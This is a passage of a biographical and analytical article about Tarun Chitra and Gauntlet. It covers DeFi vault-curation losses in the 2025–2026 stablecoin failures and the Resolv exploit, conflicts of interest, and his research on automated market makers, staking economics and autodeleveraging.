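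Depositors bear a vault's losses. Suppose a curator moves $10 million from a market paying 5 percent to one paying 9 percent. The vault earns another $400,000 a year, and the curator gets $40,000 of it. If the collateral in the new market becomes worthless, the depositors can lose the whole $10 million, while the curator loses future fees and some of its reputation. BingX's *DeFi's hardcoded-oracle failure strikes again* reports the criticism that this incentive pushes curators toward riskier collateral. The threat of withdrawals restrains curators only if depositors can judge the risk before a loss. Chitra studied the economics of curation in a 2025 paper.

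Gauntlet's early record was good. In April 2024 the price of ezETH, a token backed by staked ether, fell sharply while a Gauntlet vault was lending ether against it. Gauntlet had spread the money over three markets with different thresholds, and only the riskiest left bad debt. The vault lost 7.12 ether out of about 7,400, according to *Market Volatility*, Gauntlet's list of vault incidents. In January 2025 the issuer of a token called USD0++ announced that holders could no longer redeem it for a full dollar. In just over six hours, Gauntlet withdrew everything it had lent against the token and lost nothing.

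### The stablecoin failures of late 2025

Curators faced a harder test on 4 November 2025, when Stream Finance, which issued a dollar token called xUSD, disclosed that an outside fund manager had lost $93 million. Stream stopped redemptions, and xUSD fell below 20 cents. Curators had lent heavily against the token, and the data company Dune put the resulting bad debt at over $285 million. Deposits in curated vaults of all kinds fell from $10.3 billion to $7.5 billion, Deng reported for Jinse Finance.

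Gauntlet's vaults held no xUSD and had no bad debt. The company said it had reviewed its markets after a wave of liquidations on 10 October and left those where it suspected hidden losses. A vault run by a rival, MEV Capital, lost 3.6 percent on related collateral, according to Threshold Network's *Elixir deUSD Morpho Vault Incident Postmortem November 2025*.

Gauntlet's depositors had trouble withdrawing their money. A vault can only pay withdrawals from money that borrowers haven't taken. Other curators' vaults lent in the same healthy markets and pulled spare cash out of them as their own depositors left. In two of Gauntlet's vaults, Balanced and Frontier, less than 1 percent of deposits was available for withdrawal for about six hours, according to Del Zingaro and Alifierakis (2025), in *Market Report*. Interest rates then rose until borrowers repaid, which replenished the cash. Between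 2 and 12 November, deposits grew by 35 percent in Balanced and shrank by 20 percent in Frontier, while those in other curated vaults on Morpho fell by more than 60 percent.

Del Zingaro and Alifierakis, who work for Gauntlet, write that the company's safest vault, Prime, paid out $42.8 million, or about 40 percent of its deposits, in 48 hours. One of those figures can't be right, because together they imply deposits of about $107 million, and the two also write that Prime never fell below $130 million. They give the same $42.8 million for Balanced and Frontier, where it may be correct. Their main claim, that the vaults avoided the bad debt, doesn't depend on that figure.

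Compound, which still paid Gauntlet to manage its risk, fared worse. Three of its markets accepted as collateral deUSD, a dollar token issued by Elixir, and a version of it called sdeUSD. Elixir had lent about $68 million to Stream. On 4 November sdeUSD traded at $0.86 while Compound's oracle still showed $1.06, so borrowers could take out more than their collateral would sell for. Gauntlet recommended an emergency stop to withdrawals and new loans while Compound's voters approved new settings. Compound reopened two of the markets the next day, according to The Defiant's *Compound Resumes Withdrawals from USDC, USDS Markets*, but the third had a possible shortfall, and Gauntlet suggested that users add money to cover it. deUSD fell to about 3 cents.

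The pause was sensible, since the collateral was nearly worthless a day later. But Gauntlet wrote that its own vaults already had no exposure to deUSD or sdeUSD, while Compound was still accepting both. Part of the reason may be that a curator can leave a market in minutes, while Compound needs a vote. The important question is whether Gauntlet had given Compound's voters the same warning that it acted on for its own vaults.

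### The Resolv loss

On 22 March 2026 an attacker used a stolen key to create 80 million USR with almost no backing, then sold them. The price fell as low as 2.5 cents. Morpho's oracle kept valuing wstUSR, an interest-earning version of USR, at about $1.13, according to The Defiant's *DeFi's Curator Model Faces Scrutiny*. Anyone could buy the token for a few cents, post it as collateral and borrow about a dollar against it.

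At first there was hardly anything to borrow. Just before the attack, the main market had only about $4,900 in loans outstanding, according to *Reflections on the Resolv Protocol Exploit* (c4lvin, 2026). But Morpho's Public Allocator lets anyone move a vault's money into a market where borrowers want it, within limits the curator sets. About twenty minutes after the attack began, USDC started flowing in from Gauntlet's vaults, and for roughly 90 minutes borrowers took each new batch as it arrived. Curated vaults supplied about $6.2 million in all, 96 percent of it from Gauntlet.

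OAK Research's *The Resolv (USR) Hack* (2026) first gave the same explanation, then replaced it a day later with what it called a donation attack. Morpho lets anyone make a deposit on a vault's behalf. The attacker briefly buys most of a vault's shares with borrowed money and donates USDC to the vault through the failing market. The vault counts the donation as an asset, which raises the value of the attacker's shares, and the attacker can exchange them for USDC from elsewhere in the vault. The attacker also recovers the donated USDC by borrowing it from the failing market against worthless collateral. Morpho's documentation had warned that setting a vault's lending cap to zero would not stop this.

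The difference affects who is to blame, because curators set the limits on the Public Allocator, whereas the donation weakness was in Morpho's code. The timing suggests that both happened. The only donation attack for which OAK Research gives a time, against the curator 9Summits, came at 12:33 p.m., about eight hours after the 90 minutes when, according to c4lvin, money left Gauntlet.

OAK Research attributes Gauntlet's share of the loss to a slower response. Another curator, Re7 Labs, had spotted the attack by 2:46 a.m., about 25 minutes after it began, and the lending protocol Inverse Finance closed its affected market within 15 minutes. c4lvin notes that Gauntlet may instead have had more money in its vaults or set higher limits. The harshest criticism came from Chaos Labs, Gauntlet's old rival at Aave. *DeFi's Contagion Loop*, which Chaos Labs published, argued that firms like Gauntlet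 had automated the movement of money but left risk management to people who reacted too slowly. Chaos Labs has an obvious commercial interest in making this argument, but the order of events supports it.

Although price simulations would not have predicted a stolen key, the danger of a token collapsing while its oracle still reported the old price was familiar by then. The Defiant counted at least four such episodes in fourteen months, and Gauntlet had escaped the one involving USD0++ by acting quickly.

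Gauntlet first said that most of its vaults were unaffected and that a few high-yield ones had limited exposure. Outside observers estimated the exposure at over $7.5 million, according to DeFiPrime's *The Resolv USR Exploit*. Chaos Labs' list gives about $7.9 million for the vaults Gauntlet curated, including the Resolv vault described above. It also shows damage to the Balanced vault, formerly called Core, which was supposed to be safer than Frontier.

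EtherWorld's *Resolv Moves to Recovery Mode After Exploit Fallout* reported that Gauntlet said on 31 March it had removed the failed markets from its main vaults and was pursuing a full recovery. The share price fell at once in the older vaults, so every depositor could see the loss, but it stayed flat in the newer version, which hides the loss and can leave it with whoever withdraws last.

In June Gauntlet opened a payout of 4.37 million USDC, according to The Defiant's *Re7 Labs Opens $223K USDC Compensation Pool for USR Exploit Victims*. That is nearly three-quarters of its share of the $6.2 million. The money may not have been Gauntlet's own, because the firm had promised in March to pass on anything it recovered, and Resolv had opened its own recovery claims on 26 May. Gauntlet's list of vault incidents still had no entry for Resolv that month.

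A second theft followed in April 2026 at the exchange Drift. Chaos Labs' *Drift's Contagion Loop* counted $6.4 million of exposure in Gauntlet's vaults there. Gauntlet had retired the vaults' strategies in February, but some depositors had not yet withdrawn.

### New money from SBI

Despite these losses, the Japanese financial group SBI Holdings invested $125 million in Gauntlet, which announced the deal on 9 July 2026. The investment was more than five times what Gauntlet raised in 2022. SBI was the only investor. Gauntlet did not disclose its valuation, so the latest public figure is still the $1 billion from 2022. Gauntlet (2026) reported over $1.5 billion in its vaults and said it would use SBI's investment to add currencies such as the yen and the Mexican peso, hire staff and provide starting capital for new products. It had 40 employees, down from about 60 when it left Aave. Its customers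 included the asset manager Apollo, the exchange Coinbase and Circle, which issues USDC.

Weiss reported that SBI also owns stakes in Circle and Morpho. Gauntlet's main investor therefore has a financial interest in the dollar token and the lending platform that many of Gauntlet's vaults use.

### Robot Ventures and the conflicts of interest

Chitra also invests in the same industry through Robot Ventures, a New York venture firm he runs with Robert Leshner, the founder of Compound. Sources differ on when it began. Weiss gave 2022 in the article on Aera, and F4 Fund's *Robot Ventures Research Document* gives 2019. NFX's *Investing Profile* lists Chitra as a partner from 2020, with a fund of $4 million and a typical investment of $250,000. The earlier dates are more likely, because the firm had reached its fourth fund by August 2024.

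That fund raised $75 million, up from about $22 million for the one before, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Robot Ventures Raises $75 Million for Early-Stage Crypto Venture Capital Fund* (2024). Its backers include Haun Ventures and the investors Marc Andreessen and Chris Dixon. It invests in companies' first or second funding rounds, and Leshner said it invests more when crypto markets are down because prices are lower. NFTgators' *Robot Ventures Secures $75M Fourth Fund to Invest in Early-Stage Crypto Projects* lists earlier investments including Lido, which stakes ether for its users, EigenLayer, which lets staked ether secure other services, and Flashbots, which works on how traders get transactions into Ethereum's blocks.

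In 2019 Chitra wanted Gauntlet to be a neutral third party that owned no tokens. By 2024 Gauntlet was advising Compound and directing deposits on Morpho, a competitor of Compound, while Chitra led the fund Robot Ventures with Compound's founder. If the 2019 date for their partnership is right, the two men were already investing together when Compound commissioned Gauntlet's stress test. The fund creates a further conflict because people have a new reason to hold a token when a curator accepts it as collateral, so Gauntlet could raise the value of Robot Ventures' investments by approving their tokens. There is no public evidence that Gauntlet has done this or that the partnership changed any of its advice to Compound.

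Weiss compares vaults to mutual funds, but in the United States a mutual fund's adviser must register with the securities regulator and disclose its conflicts. Gauntlet states in the disclaimer to its November 2025 report that it is not registered as an investment adviser, investment company, broker-dealer or custodian. Its most direct public reply on independence came during the Aave dispute, after Zeller charged that Gauntlet had invented an excuse to look for other business. Morrow wrote that Gauntlet needed no excuse to "continue our mission as independent risk managers and grow our business". He did not mention Robot Ventures.

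## Research papers and public commentary, 2019 to 2026

While running Gauntlet, Chitra has published research on how blockchain markets work. His main co-authors include Guillermo Angeris (who was at Stanford when they began), Alex Evans, Theo Diamandis, Kshitij Kulkarni and the economist Mallesh Pai. Chitra wrote *The geometry of constant-function market makers* with Angeris, Evans, Diamandis and Kulkarni. *Equilibrium in closed constant-function market maker economies* (2026) cites that paper and an earlier one on the exchange Uniswap.

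### How Uniswap sets a price

Most exchanges keep an order book, a list of the prices at which people offer to buy and sell. Ethereum users pay for storage and computing, so a constantly changing list is expensive. Uniswap replaces the order book with a pool of two tokens and a formula. In *An analysis of Uniswap markets*, Angeris, Kao and colleagues (2019) asked whether this simple design would produce sensible prices. Angeris's co-authors included three people from Gauntlet and Charlie Noyes of Paradigm, which later backed Gauntlet.

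The rule is

$$xy = k$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the amounts of the two tokens and $k$ stays constant during a trade, leaving fees aside. Suppose a pool holds 100 ether and $200,000. Then $k$ is 20 million, and the pool's price is the ratio of the two amounts, $2,000 per ether. A trader who buys 10 ether leaves 90, so the dollars in the pool must rise to 20 million divided by 90, or $222,222. The trader pays about $22,222. The price for the next buyer is $2,469, and nobody can ever empty the pool because the cost rises without limit.

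If ether still sells for $2,000 elsewhere, someone can buy 10 ether there for $20,000, sell them to the pool for $22,222 and keep the difference. The sale also brings the pool's price back to $2,000. Traders who profit from price gaps in this way, known as arbitrageurs, keep the pool in line with the outside market without meaning to. A fee weakens the effect, since a gap smaller than the fee isn't worth trading on. If the fee is $\tau$ and the outside price is $m$, Angeris and colleagues showed that the pool's price $p$ stays roughly within

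$$(1-\tau)\,m \le p \le (1+\tau)\,m$$

With a fee of 0.3 percent and an outside price of $2,000, that is between $1,994 and $2,006.

This convenience costs the people who supply the pool money. Without fees, the pool is worth $2\sqrt{km}$, so its value grows only with the square root of the price. If ether doubles to $4,000, the pool is worth about $566,000, but someone who had kept the 100 ether and $200,000 would have $600,000, a difference that fees have to make up.

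Some protocols wanted to use such pools as oracles. Angeris and colleagues found that the cost of manipulating the price grows in proportion to the pool's size, but that small changes are cheap, so a protocol that reads the price shouldn't be very sensitive to them. Their results assume a large outside market and arbitrageurs who have time to react. Arbitrageurs can't react if an attacker moves the price, exploits a protocol that reads it and moves the price back in a single transaction. The paper also reports simulations by Gauntlet, which suggested that the pool would be stable in a wide range of markets.

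### When lending competes with staking

Chitra had long worried that the security of proof of stake depends on what else people can do with their tokens. In *Competitive equilibria between staking and on-chain lending* (2020), which he wrote alone, he argued that high lending returns could weaken a network's security even if nobody meant to attack it.

In most proof-of-stake systems, an attacker needs a third of the staked tokens to disrupt the network. The attacker needs 20 million tokens if holders stake 60 million, but only 3 million if holders leave 9 million staked and move the rest into lending.

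Chitra simulated 512 holders who divided their tokens between staking and a lending market modelled on Compound. Each one accepted a different amount of risk and adjusted the mix after seeing the latest returns. In the simpler version of the model, the borrowing rate $r$ is

$$U = \frac{B}{L+B}, \qquad r = U\,(0.05 + 0.45\,U)$$

where $B$ is the demand for loans, $L$ is the amount that holders have lent, and the two percentages are Compound's settings. Suppose borrowers want 10 percent of all tokens. If holders lend 5 percent of the supply, the rate is about 23 percent. If they lend 30 percent, it drops to about 4 percent.

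High lending rates therefore attract tokens, which push the rates back down. Staking corrects itself in a similar way, because each staker gets a larger share of a fixed reward when there are fewer stakers. But if the protocol keeps cutting the reward, as Bitcoin does, staking pays less and tokens move into lending. In the simulations, most tokens ended up in lending when rewards shrank, and in staking when the protocol created new tokens fast enough. Chitra proved that in one simplified case the system switches sharply between these two outcomes.

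An attacker could also cause the shift deliberately. In *How DeFi cannibalizes PoS security* (December 2019), the investor Haseeb Qureshi described an attacker borrowing large amounts of ether on Compound against dollar tokens. The borrowing raises the lending rate and draws stakers away, while the attacker loses nothing if ether's price falls. Qureshi concluded that a network must be able to raise its staking reward in response, much as a central bank changes interest rates. His firm, Dragonfly Capital, had invested in Gauntlet.

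The model makes it too easy to leave staking because it lets holders withdraw their tokens immediately, while networks such as Cosmos and Tezos make them wait. It also leaves out transaction fees, which can add to stakers' income. The crypto investment firm Galaxy has found that users have often chosen staking over DeFi lending because its returns are steadier and its immediate risk is lower. That is the opposite of the drain Chitra warned about, though such a drain remains possible on a network whose rewards keep falling.

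In June 2020 Chitra and Evans followed up with *Why Stake When You Can Borrow?*, about borrowing against tokens that remain staked, which may mean holders don't have to choose between staking and lending. Chitra returned to lending rates in *A curationary tale*, a paper on vault curation that *Split the Yield, Share the Risk* (2025) cites. *A curationary tale* is about adjusting prices as conditions change, so that a lender's total shortfall against the best strategy in hindsight grows only with the logarithm of time.

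### Who pays when an exchange runs short

Chitra's most disputed paper, from December 2025, is about perpetual futures, which are bets on a price with no expiry date. Traders usually take positions worth far more than their collateral.

Suppose a trader puts up $1,000 and buys 100 contracts at $100 each, betting that the price will rise. If the price falls to $90, the collateral is gone. The exchange tries to sell the position before then, but if the price jumps straight to $88, the loss is $1,200 and $200 is missing. The exchange's insurance fund pays first. If the fund runs out, the exchange turns to autodeleveraging, the forced closing of profitable positions. It matches the failed buyer with a trader who bet on a fall, and closes both positions at $90 instead of $88. The second trader gives up $2 on each of 100 contracts, which covers the missing $200.

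An exchange that closes winning traders' positions has to decide which ones to close. According to *Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2026), a revised version of the paper, Huobi introduced the practice in 2015, and BitMEX began ranking traders by profit times leverage a year later. Exchanges that handle well over 95 percent of perpetuals trading, including Binance and Hyperliquid, now use this kind of ranked queue.

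Chitra prefers sharing the loss in proportion to profits. If the shortfall is $6 million and two winners have profits of $8 million and $4 million, proportional sharing takes $4 million from the first and $2 million from the second. A queue can take all $6 million from the first, leaving that winner with $2 million while the other keeps $4 million. Chitra proves that, under mild conditions, proportional sharing is the only rule that never reverses the order of the winners, takes the same percentages if every amount doubles, and prevents anyone from gaining by splitting one account into several. But these properties do not account for leverage, and exchanges defend the queue by arguing that it closes the riskiest winning positions first.

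The paper's main theorem is that no fixed rule can keep a large exchange solvent, treat its winners fairly and preserve its revenue. Taking a lot from the biggest winners pays the debts but drives away customers who generate fees. Taking little leaves debts unpaid, and a bigger insurance fund uses up the fees. The theorem applies only when losses exceed the fees that an exchange can afford to set aside. Otherwise, Chitra writes, all three goals may be achievable.

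He compares Hyperliquid's losses of about $100 million with at most $250,000 of fees from the same few minutes to show that October 2025 fits this condition. But an insurance fund can collect fees for months between crashes, so the comparison makes the condition seem more easily met than it is.

The theorem also defines fairness in an odd way, by comparing the largest profit left after autodeleveraging with the total shortfall that winners cover. With $n$ traders, a typical largest profit of $b_n$ and a share $\theta$ of the shortfall to cover, this ratio behaves like

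$$\frac{b_n}{\theta n}$$

Total losses grow with the number of traders, but the largest single profit grows more slowly, so the ratio shrinks toward zero. Chitra concludes that as exchanges grow, autodeleveraging must become more frequent or harsher for top traders, but that doesn't follow. If ten copies of the earlier example were on one exchange, with a $60 million shortfall and twenty winners, proportional sharing would still take exactly half of every profit, yet the ratio would fall from 4/6 to 4/60. The theorem holds for its own definition of fairness, but a trader would more likely ask what share of the profit is gone, and that share need not change as the exchange grows.

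### The $653 million figure

The paper's data come from the crash of 10 October 2025, when exchanges liquidated $19 billion of positions, according to Protos' *Outdated algorithm caused $650M excess losses on Hyperliquid, report*. Hyperliquid liquidated $2.1 billion in twelve minutes, and it autodeleveraged positions in 19,337 wallets that day. It publishes enough data for outsiders to reconstruct much of what happened.

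According to Gauntlet's announcement of 9 December, *Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025) estimated that Hyperliquid and Binance had imposed roughly $653 million of unnecessary losses on winning traders. On X, Chitra put the excess losses at 28 times the potential bad debt. The figure was based on Hyperliquid's account-level data because Binance doesn't publish its own.

Jeff Yan of Hyperliquid replied, "Those who can, do. Those who can't, fud" (spread fear, uncertainty and doubt). He accused Chitra of lying about how autodeleveraging relates to Hyperliquid's insurance fund but, as Protos noted, did not answer the claim of waste. Some Hyperliquid supporters said investments in its competitors had biased Chitra.

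Dan Robinson, a co-author of Uniswap's technical papers, made a more precise objection. *Autodeleveraging, Hyperliquid, and the $653m Debate* (Thogiti, 2025) explains it with an example. A trader who bet against 2 ether fails and leaves a $1,500 debt. The first winner in the queue holds the opposite bet on 1 ether, with $1,500 in the account. Hyperliquid would close that position against half of the failed one, costing the winner about $750. Chitra's model would take the full $1,500, including the winner's own collateral. Robinson also asked what Chitra had added up to reach $653 million. Thogiti agreed with Robinson on both points, but thought Chitra was right that queues can concentrate losses on a few winners and that exchanges should measure this.

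Chitra accepted the main correction. The version of 18 February 2026 counts only lost profits, not collateral, and estimates the excess at $45.0 million to $51.7 million, less than a tenth of the original figure. The $653.6 million is still in the paper. The abstract describes it as the size of the positions closed, but the empirical section describes it as the result of a theoretical queue that takes whole accounts. Chitra links the old and new figures through the typical winner's account, which held 6.66 times its profit, but dividing $653.6 million by 6.66 gives about $98 million, roughly twice the new estimate.

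Chitra's new estimate, that winners lost $60.1 million when $15.1 million would have been enough, also has a problem. The smaller number is the gap between the market price and the closing price, multiplied by the number of contracts Hyperliquid closed. In the earlier example that is $2 times 100 contracts, which is exactly what the winner gives up at the moment of closing, so the two totals should match at that moment. Chitra values the accounts at the end of each wave of closings, so most of the $45 million difference must come from later price moves or from errors in the reconstruction. If it comes from price moves, it is largely profit that winners missed because they were out of the market for a few more seconds. The benchmark also takes the number of closed contracts as given, so it can't show that Hyperliquid closed too many.

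Yan had argued after the crash that autodeleveraging made users hundreds of millions of dollars overall, by closing their bets on falling prices at favourable moments. A trader whose bet is closed near the bottom misses the last of the fall but avoids the rebound. Chitra's longest calculation stops five seconds after each wave, so it doesn't test Yan's claim.

His evidence on who bore the losses is stronger. In an average wave, the worst-hit winning trader lost 75 percent under Hyperliquid's queue. Sharing the losses by position size would have cut that to about 12 percent.

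In a follow-up the same month, *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026), Chitra, Thogiti and two colleagues treat a crash as a series of rounds. In each round the exchange decides how much of the shortfall to cover and whose profits to use, then sees the result and adjusts. They measure regret, which here is the accumulated penalty for covering the wrong amount or concentrating the burden. Regret can grow at a constant rate under a queue with fixed priorities, while an adaptive rule can shrink the average regret per round toward zero.

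In a replay of October's data, Hyperliquid's queue reached about 50 percent of the follow-up paper's upper limit on regret. The paper's own algorithm reached 2.6 percent according to the abstract and 3.4 percent according to the introduction. The best method tested reduced the excess from as much as $51.7 million to $3 million. A replay can't show how traders would have behaved under different rules, and the $51.7 million rests on the same kind of benchmark as before. The follow-up does address the problem that an exchange has to choose its budget before it knows what prices it will get for the failed positions.

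Others have used the idea of a three-way trade-off. *Auto reverse-engineering the Hyperliquid risk engine, with some agentic help* (Marziano, June 2026) uses it to frame an analysis of how Hyperliquid ranks winning traders and closes their positions.

### Podcasts, talks and remarks on AI

Chitra regularly hosts *The Chopping Block*, Unchained's podcast on crypto news, with Qureshi, Tom Schmidt and Robert Leshner, his partner at Robot Ventures. After the October crash, the hosts recorded an episode with Doug Colkitt, founder of the exchange Ambient Finance, about autodeleveraging and the traders who lost their hedges. A trader who owns ether and bets against the same amount should lose nothing overall when the price falls. If the exchange closes the bet because it is profitable, the trader is left holding unhedged ether in a crash. Chitra's estimate of lost profits covers only a few seconds,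 so it doesn't include the losses these traders took afterward.

He has also presented his papers in talks and interviews. He presented slides titled *Competitive Equilibria Between Staking and Lending* at the Stanford Blockchain Conference on 20 February 2020. On 16 December 2025, a week after announcing the autodeleveraging paper, Gauntlet (2025) posted an interview with him from The Block's *The Big Brain Podcast* about why exchanges should update their methods.

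On Epicenter in September 2020, Chitra drew on his years in hardware to call the United States "completely uncompetitive" in chip manufacturing. He said the supply chain was entirely in Asia, had taken decades to build and could not simply move. He was right about the decades, but his claim about Asia was too broad, because the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. He also dismissed the prospect of advanced production in the United States, which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has since started in Arizona.

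In the same interview he talked about AI, mainly to explain Gauntlet's methods. He said a neural network learns from examples and then gives one answer for each new case, with no estimate of how wrong it might be. He thought this suited traders, who want the highest expected return, but not Gauntlet's insurance-style analysis. This is a fair description of a basic network that predicts a single number, but many networks do give probabilities, and researchers had developed ways of estimating a network's uncertainty well before 2020.

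He also compared crypto with AI around 2010 to 2012. He described AI then as partly holdovers from the 1990s and partly people building odd things and calling them sentient, and said the "hooligans" turned out to be right. He felt the same was starting to happen in crypto.

Chitra discussed language models with Tristan Yver on the Y-Axis Podcast, in an episode titled *Mathematics, Zero Knowledge Proofs & LLMs*. The episode is undated, but it came after Gauntlet's March 2022 funding round, which its description mentions. The description does not include his views on the models. The online encyclopedia IQ.wiki also lists an article by him on automated governance, a subject close to Gauntlet's early plan for automatic proposals.

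His 2026 papers apply ideas from machine learning to exchanges, not to the behaviour of AI systems. These ideas include reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the results of its decisions, and formal definitions of fairness. His 2020 remarks on uncertainty are about the reliability of financial predictions, and none of his comments described here concerns AI alignment or safety.
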